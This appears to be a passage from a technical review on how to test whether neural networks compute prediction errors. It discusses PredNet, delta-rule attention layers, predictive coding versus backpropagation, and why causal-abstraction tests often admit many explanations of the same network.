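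Tests often fail the second check. For example, a linear probe for the error also succeeds on a network that only stores the input and the earlier prediction. Running the probe on such a network would reveal the problem.

Even when designers build an error signal into a network, the trained network may make little use of it, because the design fixes the connections but training sets the weights.

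### PredNet

PredNet is a network that predicts the next frame of a video. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, built it from a stack of layers, each with four kinds of unit:

- Representation units (R) hold the layer's estimate and carry it from frame to frame.
- Prediction units (Â) turn this estimate into a prediction of the layer's input.
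- Target units (A) hold the actual input.
- Error units (E) carry the difference A − Â, with separate units for positive and negative differences.

In the lowest layer, the target A is the video frame. In each higher layer, the network computes A from the errors of the layer below. For every frame, the network first updates its estimates from the top layer down, then compares predictions with targets from the bottom layer up, so the predictions exist before the comparison. Separate units represent the signed difference between prediction and target. The video affects the estimates only through these errors. The design does not guarantee that the updates reduce the errors, because that depends on the learned weights.

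The network can also undo the subtraction by adding the error back to its prediction. If it predicts a brightness of 0.5 and the frame has 0.8, the error is 0.3, and adding 0.3 to 0.5 recovers 0.8. A PredNet that outputs this sum as its next prediction predicts that the next frame will be the same as the last one. This is error correction with a gain of 1, but a network with no error units could give the same outputs by storing the last frame.

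For comparison, Lotter and colleagues trained a similar network that passes on the activations A instead of the errors. The table shows how well several versions predicted dashboard camera videos.

| Network | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| PredNet, penalty on errors in the lowest layer only | 3.13 |
| PredNet, smaller penalties on errors in upper layers too | 3.33 |
| Passes on errors in the lowest layer, activations elsewhere | 3.41 |
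| Passes on activations in every layer | 3.67 |
| Copies the last frame | 7.95 |

Passing on errors improves prediction, and the comparison network remained less accurate even with twice as many filters. But the network without built-in errors achieves almost nine tenths of PredNet's improvement over copying the previous frame, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has error units.

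The two networks would make a useful pair for checking tests. However, the comparison network is an imperfect negative control, because its representation units receive the input and retain their previous state, so they could learn to subtract one from the other. A network with hand-set weights, such as one that keeps a sum and a count, would be a safer control.

### Penalising errors at one level or at every level

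PredNet's training loss is a weighted sum of the activity of its error units, and its designers choose the weight for each layer. Lotter and colleagues tried counting only the lowest layer, and also giving each upper layer a tenth of the lowest layer's weight. Weighting all layers equally made the predictions considerably worse.

If the training loss includes only the lowest layer's error, the upper layers are not directly trained to predict their own inputs. Suppose the target A in an upper layer is 4. If Â is 0, the unit for positive differences outputs 4, as an ordinary feedforward unit would. If Â is 10, the unit for negative differences outputs 6. Training can produce either value of Â if it helps the network predict the video. The upper error units still compute the difference between A and Â, but that difference is a prediction error only if Â has become a prediction of A.

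Including the upper layers' errors in the loss rewards accurate predictions in those layers, but training can also lower the loss by shrinking the targets, which depend on learned weights. Halving both the target A and the prediction Â halves the error without making the prediction more accurate relative to its target.

A simple classifier identified faces more accurately from the network's representations when training penalised prediction errors in every layer. Penalising errors in only the lowest layer worked better for estimating a car's steering angle.

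### Responses to surprise in every kind of unit

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, compared a version of PredNet with penalties at every level to recordings from monkeys. Like neurons in the visual cortex, many of the network's units responded strongly when an image appeared or disappeared. They also responded to illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image has none.

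Units in PredNet's first layer above the pixels also responded less to long bars than to short ones. Setting the feedback from the next layer to zero weakened this effect, by a median of 16% in the error units and 33% in the target units. This is good evidence that feedback contributes to the effect in PredNet, as it did in Rao and Ballard's model. Cooling a higher visual area in monkeys similarly weakens the effect in neurons below it.

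In another experiment, which is more useful for judging tests of error units, the researchers trained PredNet on five pairs of images, then followed some first images with an unexpected second one. The table shows how much larger the average response was to unexpected images than to expected ones.

| Kind of unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 90% | 109% | 108% |
| Target | 78% | 109% | 108% |
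| Representation | 18% | 19% | 30% |

All three kinds of unit responded more to surprise, although only one is designed to carry errors. The target units did so because of errors in the layer below, and the representation units because they receive errors as input. A researcher who did not know the design and looked only for stronger responses to surprise would label all three as error units. Ali and colleagues used a similar criterion for their energy-saving networks, so some of the units they counted as error units may only receive errors from other units.

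Some of the brain-like responses can arise without error units. After training on rotating faces, PredNet's units responded more strongly to caricatures than to average faces. VGG16, an ordinary feedforward image network, showed a somewhat weaker version of the same effect after being trained to judge whether two pictures showed the same face. Lotter and colleagues claim that PredNet's architecture is sufficient to produce these responses, not that it is required.

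Error units can also be mistaken for detectors of scene structure. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond differently to the same edge depending on which side of it the object lies. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, found units like this in PredNet. They made up 20–40% of the suitable units in the error modules of the upper three layers, and they were also common in some representation modules. A version of PredNet trained on unchanging frames had no significant share of them. Someone who tested only how these units respond to edges would probably miss that many of them carry errors.

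Ye and colleagues also silenced these units while PredNet predicted videos of moving squares. In most modules, this raised the prediction error more than silencing other units did, even when the researchers matched the two groups for how strongly they responded to the videos. This matching makes the comparison fairer than one with randomly chosen units. The result shows that these units matter for prediction, but not how they contribute.

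### Whether PredNet behaves as predictive coding requires

Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, trained PredNet on a harder set of videos, in which people perform everyday actions such as putting something on a table. They concluded that it does not completely follow the principles of predictive coding, for two main reasons:

1. The average error rose from the lower layers to the upper ones in every video they plotted, whereas they expected it to fall as each layer explained part of the input.
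2. Networks with a penalty on the lowest layer alone scored better on every measure than networks with penalties at every level, although predictive coding reduces errors at every level.

Both results are less damaging than they seem. For the first result, learned weights set the scale of the upper targets, so a layer can have larger errors because its targets are larger. Dividing each layer's error by the size of its target would be fairer. Predictive coding also lowers a weighted sum of errors over repeated steps, which doesn't require each layer to have a smaller error than the one below. For the second result, all the measures were of the predicted frame's quality, which is what a penalty on the lowest layer trains the network to improve.

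A third, more telling observation is that the representation units in the lowest layer behaved differently from those in all the other layers. Rane and colleagues suggest that the lowest layer generates the next frame, while the rest act as one deep network that processes its errors. One would expect this if training does not require the upper layers to make predictions of their own. Researchers could test this directly by measuring whether each upper layer's Â matches its target better than a constant does.

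The action videos also showed that PredNet sometimes copies the last frame rather than predicting any change. It did this when the previous two frames gave no sign of movement. When the researchers fed its predictions back in as input, it went back to copying after two steps.

PredNet also differs from Rao and Ballard's scheme by design. It updates its estimates once per frame instead of letting them settle, its upper layers predict signals derived from errors instead of the estimates below, and its training uses backpropagation. Millidge and colleagues say it is unclear how much PredNet's departure from a standard predictive coding network affects its behaviour. So PredNet is a good positive control for tests that look for a subtraction, especially in its lowest layer, but a poor one for tests of predictive coding as a whole.

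### Delta-rule layers in language models

Some recent language models include a simpler kind of built-in error. Instead of keeping every past key and value, linear attention combines them in a table of fixed size, a matrix S. To store a value v under a key k, the layer adds their product:

S ← S + v kᵀ

To look up k, it computes S k. A delta-rule layer first looks up what the table already returns for the key, and then stores only the difference:

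S ← S + b(v − S k)kᵀ

Here b is a gain between 0 and 1 that the layer computes for each token, and the keys have length 1. Suppose the layer stores the value 3 twice under the key 1, with b = 1. With the additive rule, the table returns 3 after the first write and 6 after the second. With the delta rule, it also returns 3 after the first write, but the error on the second is 3 − 3 = 0, so it still returns 3.

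In the terms used for in-context learning, the additive rule is one gradient step starting from zero, and the delta rule makes one correction per example. After a delta update, the table returns (1 − b)S k + bv for the same key, so the error has shrunk by the fraction b. This error is the difference between v and what the table returns for k, where both k and v come from text the model has already read. It is not the model's error in predicting the next word.

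*The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) cites a line of work on such layers that runs from a 2021 paper by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber to two architectures from 2025, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe delta-rule models as subtracting the current read before writing a new value. But a program can run the same rule without that subtraction. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives the update in a typical layer as

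S ← S(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two forms are equal. With a single number for S and a key of 1, this is (1 − b)S + bv, the same weighted average as in the thermometer network that never computes an error. To use a delta-rule layer as a positive control, researchers would therefore have to check that their code actually computes v − S k.

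### When the error term does no work

Even when the code computes the error, the subtraction may change nothing. Suppose a layer has stored the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and now stores 5 under (0, 1). These keys are orthogonal (at right angles), so the table returns 0 for the new key and the error is 5 − 0 = 5, the same as the new value. In general, when a new key is orthogonal to every stored key, S k is zero and v − S k equals v. With b = 1, the additive rule and the delta rule then make the same update.

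They differ when keys overlap. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the table already returns 1.8 for it, so the error is 3.2.

| | Lookup of the first key (stored value 3) | Lookup of the second key (stored value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 6 | 6.8 |
| Delta rule, b = 1 | 4.92 | 5 |

The delta rule returns the newer value exactly and disturbs the older one less.

Keys with 128 entries allow at most 128 mutually orthogonal directions, so some keys must overlap in a long text. If the keys pointed in random directions, two keys would typically overlap by only about 0.09, but these overlaps add up. After storing 32 unrelated items, an additive table queried with a new key would return noise about half the size of a typical value (√(32/128) = 0.5). The subtraction could therefore matter a good deal, unless training keeps the keys apart or the layer discards old items quickly.

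Researchers could measure this in a trained model by dividing the size of S k by the size of v at each token. They could also replace v − S k with v at selected tokens and see how much the model's predictions change. A ratio near zero, or an unchanged prediction, would show that the layer behaves like an additive memory at those tokens.

Performance comparisons do not answer this question, but one of them bears on whether strict error correction is the best rule. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use one set of gates to control how much the layer erases and another to control how much it writes. For a single number with a key of 1, the update (leaving out gradual forgetting) is

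S ← S − bS + wv

where b is the erase gate and w is the write gate. If b and w are equal, this is error correction. If b = 0.5 and w = 1, storing 3 a second time changes the table from 3 to 4.5 even though the error was zero. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, this design had the best overall results in a comparison that included Gated DeltaNet and the layer used in Kimi Linear. This is some evidence that a language model's memory can benefit from departing from strict error correction.

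### Predictive coding and backpropagation

A network may also have used prediction errors to learn, even if it computes none once trained. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which passes the output error backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Predictive coding gives the same weight changes only under some conditions.

Suppose a network has an input x = 1, one hidden unit h = w₁x, and an output w₂h. If both weights are 1 and the correct output is 3, the network outputs 1 and its error is 2. Backpropagation changes w₂ in proportion to error × h = 2, and w₁ in proportion to error × w₂ × x = 2.

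To train this network by predictive coding, researchers fix the output at 3 and let h settle before changing any weights. The network now has two errors, h − w₁x at the hidden unit and 3 − w₂h at the output. The sum of their squares is smallest when h = 2, so h settles there and both errors are 1. The change in w₁ is then proportional to 1 × x = 1, and the change in w₂ to 1 × h = 2.

| Learning rule | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
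|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive coding, after settling | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with an output variance of 100 (changes multiplied by 100) | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Predictive coding, each change calculated when the error first arrives | 2 | 2 |

The rules differ because h moves before the weights change. If the right answer has only a weak effect on the hidden unit, h hardly moves and the difference almost disappears. In the third row, the output error is weighted a hundredth as much, so h settles at about 1.02 instead of 2.

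The timing of the weight changes can make the match exact. In the last row, the network calculates the change in w₂ while h is still 1 and the output error is still 2. The hidden unit then takes one full step, from 1 to 3, which creates an error of 2 below it. The network uses that error to calculate the change in w₁. Both conditions also work in deeper networks.

After training, the network is no longer given the correct answer, so the hidden unit settles at w₁x, where both errors are zero, and the output is w₂w₁x. A network trained this way therefore runs as an ordinary feedforward network, with no prediction errors to detect.

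### Inferring the learning rule

If two learning rules make identical changes from the same start, no test on the finished weights can distinguish them. Rules that make different changes can also produce the same finished weights if they start from different places. With very small steps, backpropagation takes the toy network's weights from 1 and 1 to about 1.73 and 1.73, while predictive coding with settling takes them to about 1.64 and 1.82. Both products are 3, so both networks give the right answer. But backpropagation also ends at 1.64 and 1.82 if it starts from 1 and 1.275, so a researcher who doesn't know the starting weights can't tell from the finished ones which rule produced them.

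Records from the training run are much more informative. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks with four learning rules. Two were common forms of backpropagation, and two were alternatives that carry errors backwards through separate feedback weights. During training, they recorded summary statistics such as the median weight and the overall size of the activations, then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these records.

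The best classifier rarely confused the rules, and it did almost as well on types of network it had not seen. Most of its mistakes were between the two forms of backpropagation. It could also separate rules that had produced networks of similar accuracy, so it was not just detecting which networks performed better. Measurements spread across the whole run worked better than the same number taken close together.

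This is good evidence that learning rules leave traces during training, but not that the traces remain in a finished network. The closest test used weight statistics averaged over the run and still worked fairly well, but that average includes the early stages of training. Nayebi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which averaged activity of the kind recorded from the visual cortex of adult monkeys was not enough to distinguish many types of learning rule.

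Predictive coding was not one of the four rules. A classifier like this can only assign labels it was trained on, so it would give a network trained by predictive coding one of those four. To add predictive coding, researchers would need to train some networks with it and others with backpropagation, from the same starting weights and preferably with settings under which the two rules differ.

Another approach calculates how each learning rule should change the hidden activity and compares this with the observed change. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses it to distinguish supervised learning, which uses a detailed error for each output, from reinforcement learning, which uses only a reward. In a brain–machine interface, a decoder turns recorded neural activity into an output such as cursor movement, so the experimenters know the output weights. In simulated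 networks, the method identified the right rule when these weights differed enough from the feedback weights assumed for the supervised rule. When the two sets of weights are similar, both rules should produce similar changes in activity.

Activity during training could distinguish backpropagation even from the version of predictive coding that makes identical weight changes. In the toy example, when the network is given the right answer, the hidden unit moves from 1 to 3 under predictive coding but stays at 1 under backpropagation.

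## Why several algorithms can pass the same tests

Passing a test supports a candidate algorithm only if rival algorithms would probably fail it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. For example, measurements that depend only on the sum of two numbers identify the sum, but neither of the numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable under a set of criteria if it meets them and no incompatible explanation does. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

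### Causal abstraction

Researchers often state their criteria in terms of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map turns the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. A researcher can change the network's activations, run the network and translate the result, or she can translate the change into one on the algorithm's variables and run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same result for every intervention she allows.

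In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which use only values that arise on other inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The strictest maps give each variable its own set of units. Distributed maps, such as those from distributed alignment search, convert the activations into new coordinates and give each variable some of these. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between two models under interventions may not show where the network represents each variable, so location needs a separate criterion.

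### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that the researchers could list every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

In one experiment, researchers found 85 different circuits in a neural network that still computed XOR perfectly when everything outside the circuit was deleted. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, counting some activations as 1 and the rest as 0. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

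They also did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and searching for its location in the network. They tried two formulas for XOR and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. So the tests did not identify a unique circuit, a unique interpretation of a circuit, a unique algorithm or a unique location for an algorithm.

A second XOR network in the same paper shows how one neuron can have two meanings. In one of its circuits, a neuron in the second hidden layer has three levels of activation, and the researchers can draw the boundary between 0 and 1 in two places:

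| Inputs | Activation | Reading with the boundary at 0.151 | Reading with the boundary at 0.397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0 and one 1 | Below 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Between the two boundaries | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Above 0.397 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower boundary, the neuron signals that the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses this to get XOR. With the higher boundary and the same activations, it signals that both inputs are 1. The output neuron can then use only the neighbouring neuron's value, which on this reading is already XOR.

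Some of the other readings differ only in cases that never occur. For instance, one neuron could compute "not both, or neither" or just "not both". These agree on every input, because "neither" is true only when "not both" is true. An intervention that made "neither" true and "not both" false could separate them, but the circuit-first search included no interventions, so its huge counts overstate the problem for researchers who do intervene. The algorithm-first search did include interventions, and in this second network it ruled out all but four of 56 formulas for XOR.

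As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

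Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In these searches, each variable had its own neurons. With distributed maps, the choice of map matters even more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as judged by interchange interventions. The proof makes four further assumptions:

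- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations in each layer identify the input. A complex enough map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and use them as coordinates for the network's activations. After an intervention, the inverse map can produce activations that make the remaining layers output the algorithm's answer, so the map does most of the computing rather than the network.

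Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly even when their weights were random. It also matched fully trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less accurately.

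A map that finds an algorithm in a network with random weights gives no evidence that training produced the algorithm. However, the learned maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that were absent from the maps' training data.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the network represents each variable along straight directions in its activation space. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and the match improved roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model,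 although small recurrent networks do have them. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but the linearity of the representations is still an assumption.

### Linear maps and prediction errors

Even if the assumption is right, it isn't enough to tell whether a network computes prediction errors, because an error is a linear combination of an input and a prediction. For instance, the network that only averages an input x and an old mean m passes the interchange test for an error variable under a linear map with the coordinates x − m and m. With x = 8 and m = 4, replacing the error of 4 with an error of −2 from another run changes the network's output from 6 to 3, which is also what error correction would output.

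Many studies allow only rotations, which are linear maps that keep the coordinates at right angles. In this network, with a rotation that isolates x − m, swapping that value must leave x + m at 12 and the output at 6, so the error variable fails the test. No other rotation of the two units passes either.

But a test that uses rotations can also give the wrong result. Suppose the network has a third unit that is always 0 in normal use and has an outgoing weight of √2. A rotation can pick out the direction (½, −½, 1/√2). Swapping the value along this direction changes the activations from (8, 4, 0) to about (6.5, 5.5, −2.12). The first two units still contribute 6 to the output and the third contributes −3, so the network outputs 3. This works for any pair of runs, so the averaging network passes the test perfectly.

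*Parasite Features* (2026) reports related failures in experiments where linear maps linked causally unrelated features so that they behaved like a variable the researchers had proposed. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps were more likely to find spurious pathways, but rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in the tasks that needed those maps. A perfect score for an error variable is therefore weak evidence until researchers check which connections produced it.

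### Non-uniqueness in language models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but in several 2026 studies they searched for alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This suggests that explanations of models this size, like those of small networks, are not unique. If the circuits do have the same function, they differ mainly in where the computation happens, and researchers could still agree on what the model computes.

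*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable differences in how researchers carried out an analysis led to circuits that were not interchangeable in function, so the choice of analysis could change the explanation.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The problem may therefore be smaller for some behaviours than the XOR counts suggest. However, tests of error signals often use ambiguous inputs, for which alternatives may be most common.

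### Reading a network as minimising free energy

Instead of searching for an algorithm inside a network, researchers can re-describe the whole network as carrying out Bayesian inference. This approach uses a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce observations. Variational free energy measures how badly a set of beliefs about those causes fits the model and the observations:

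F = average of [ln Q(causes) − ln P(observations, causes)]

Q gives the current beliefs, P is the generative model, and the average is over Q. F is never smaller than the surprise of the observations, −ln P(observations). If Q can be any distribution, F reaches that minimum when Q equals the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a unit's activity x stands for the probability that the heating has failed. As in the earlier example, the prior probability of failure is 0.1, and a cold reading has a probability of 0.8 if the heating has failed and 0.1 if it works. After a cold reading, the free energy is

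F = x ln(x/0.08) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.09)

where 0.08 is 0.1 × 0.8 and 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1. Gradient descent on F changes x in proportion to

ln(0.08/0.09) − ln(x/(1 − x))

so x settles at 0.47, the Bayesian answer. Now take an ordinary unit whose activity grows with its summed input and shrinks through a leak equal to ln(x/(1 − x)). If it receives a weight of 3.58 when the reading is cold and a constant input of −3.70, its summed input is −0.12, which is ln(0.08/0.09). The unit therefore follows the same equation. When the reading is not cold, it settles at 0.024, which again is the Bayesian answer.

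In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) generalise this construction to networks with a recurrent middle layer and an output layer that chooses actions. They assume that the activity and the connection strengths both follow gradient descent on the same cost function, and that a chemical signal adjusts learning in the output layer after a delay. They integrate the equation for the activity to recover the cost function, then show that it matches, term by term, the free energy of a particular generative model, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time.

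| Part of the network | Bayesian reading |
|---|---|
| Activity in the middle layer | Probabilities of the hidden states |
| Activity in the output layer | Probabilities of the possible decisions |
| Connection strengths | Beliefs about how states, observations and decisions are related |
| Adjustable parts of the firing thresholds | Prior beliefs about states and decisions |
| Chemical signal that adjusts learning | Risk |

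The complete class theorem guarantees that, for any admissible decision rule and cost function, some generative model and prior beliefs make the rule's decisions Bayes-optimal. A rule is admissible, roughly, if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

This generality limits what the interpretation can show about algorithms. The error-correcting and averaging thermometers give the same outputs, so any generative model that makes one optimal makes the other optimal too. The heating unit also settles on the Bayesian answer without predicting a temperature and subtracting it from the reading. Its equation subtracts a leak that depends on the unit's own activity, but the difference measures how far the unit is from settling and is not a prediction error.

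The outputs also don't determine the generative model. The heating unit is equally optimal if the prior probability of failure is 0.05 and a cold reading has probabilities of about 0.546 and 0.0324. Isomura and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming a relation between the thresholds and the connection strengths. Their detailed construction also requires learning and activity to minimise the same cost function, so it does not directly cover a transformer whose weights are fixed after training by backpropagation.

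### The reply that the reading makes predictions

Proponents recognise the worry that free-energy minimisation can describe any data. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) reply that researchers can apply the principle to a particular system and test whether it predicts how that system will change.

Researchers grew rat cortical neurons on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them with 32 signals mixed from two hidden sources. Half the signals took their value from the first source 75% of the time and from the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Some neurons began responding selectively to one source. The researchers estimated a generative model from the neurons' early responses alone, then used it to predict how the connections would change and how the neurons would respond after training.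 They report that the predictions held. Drugs that raised or lowered the neurons' excitability also disrupted the inference, in a way consistent with altered prior beliefs.

The predicted learning curve could have been wrong, which answers the charge that the Bayesian reading can't be tested. But the experiment tests an equation for learning, in which connections strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together, with a correction for overall activity. A researcher who adopted the same equation without the Bayesian reading would make the same predictions, so the experiment supports the equation but doesn't show that any neurons carry prediction errors.

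In *Waves of prediction*, Friston (2019) distinguishes predictive coding, a process theory about how the brain might implement a more general principle, from the principle itself. He writes that every version of predictive coding needs separate populations for expectations and errors, which must excite and inhibit each other in a feedback loop. Recordings and interventions could refute these claims even if the free-energy reading of the network still held.

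### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatic reply is that explanations only need to predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position and cite a dispute over interventions that work through pathways a network does not normally use. Defenders of these interventions replied that the resulting explanations still helped people predict and control the network's behaviour.

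This reply works for error correction and averaging as long as the network stays intact. Adding 2 degrees to the reading raises the thermometer's next estimate by 1 degree, whichever algorithm the network runs. But the two networks respond differently to damaged weights, so an engineer who plans to prune or edit the weights needs to know which algorithm her network runs.

### Adding criteria

Researchers who want a unique explanation can add criteria, such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for needing one more neuron than another. In the thermometer example, choosing the simplest explanation can give the wrong answer. Averaging requires only an estimate, so it is the simpler explanation even for a network that its designers built with an error unit.

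Requiring an explanation to cover the whole network corrects this mistake. Explaining the error-correcting network as one that computes an average leaves its error unit unexplained, even though silencing that unit stops the estimate from changing. This requirement is less decisive when variables are spread over many units. A network that represents both x and m also has a direction for x − m, so an explanation based on prediction error can appear to cover everything.

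Testing on new inputs does not help here, because the map from x and m to x − m is correct for every input. It is a good way to detect maps that memorise, as the experiment with new names showed.

Barez and colleagues recommend judging explanations on five criteria together: how well they identify the components that matter, how completely they account for the behaviour, how stable they are across training runs and settings, whether interventions confirm them, and whether people can understand them. Using all five makes a chance result less likely, but stability could mislead here, because if every training run produces a network that stores x and m, researchers will find x − m every time.

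Tests of individual connections, such as raising only the copy of the estimate that goes into the subtraction, separate the two algorithms more directly. They would also expose the silent third unit, because it receives neither an input nor a prediction in normal use. These tests are difficult in practice because researchers have to isolate the connections in a network whose variables may share thousands of units.

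### One algorithm in two notations

Some algorithms that seem different are the same algorithm with different labels. Two of the formulas that Méloux and colleagues found in their second XOR network were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both, or neither)". Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate values turns one into the other, so counting them as two algorithms exaggerates how much they differ.

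The same is true of h + K(x − h) and (1 − K)h + Kx, which are algebraically equal, unless "error correction" means that a separate signal carries x − h and drives the update. Whether a network has such a signal depends on its parts and connections, not on how the equation is written.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) proposes looking for what different networks share instead of describing each network's circuitry. It reports a single direction for subject–verb agreement that recurs in six language models. In networks that track a temperature, this approach would probably find the temperature estimate, because both algorithms need it. It would reveal an error signal only if the networks shared one and depended on it.

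A network may also fall between the two. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises causal abstraction for giving a yes-or-no verdict, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. Suppose a thermometer network sends 0.3 of the error through an error unit and makes the rest of its correction by averaging:

h_new = h + 0.3(x − h) + 0.2x − 0.2h

When the reading drops from 20 to 10 degrees, the estimate falls to 15, as it does in the other two networks. If researchers silence the error unit, the estimate falls only to 18, so the error unit is responsible for 3 of the 5 degrees of correction. Reporting that share is more informative than choosing one label for the whole network.
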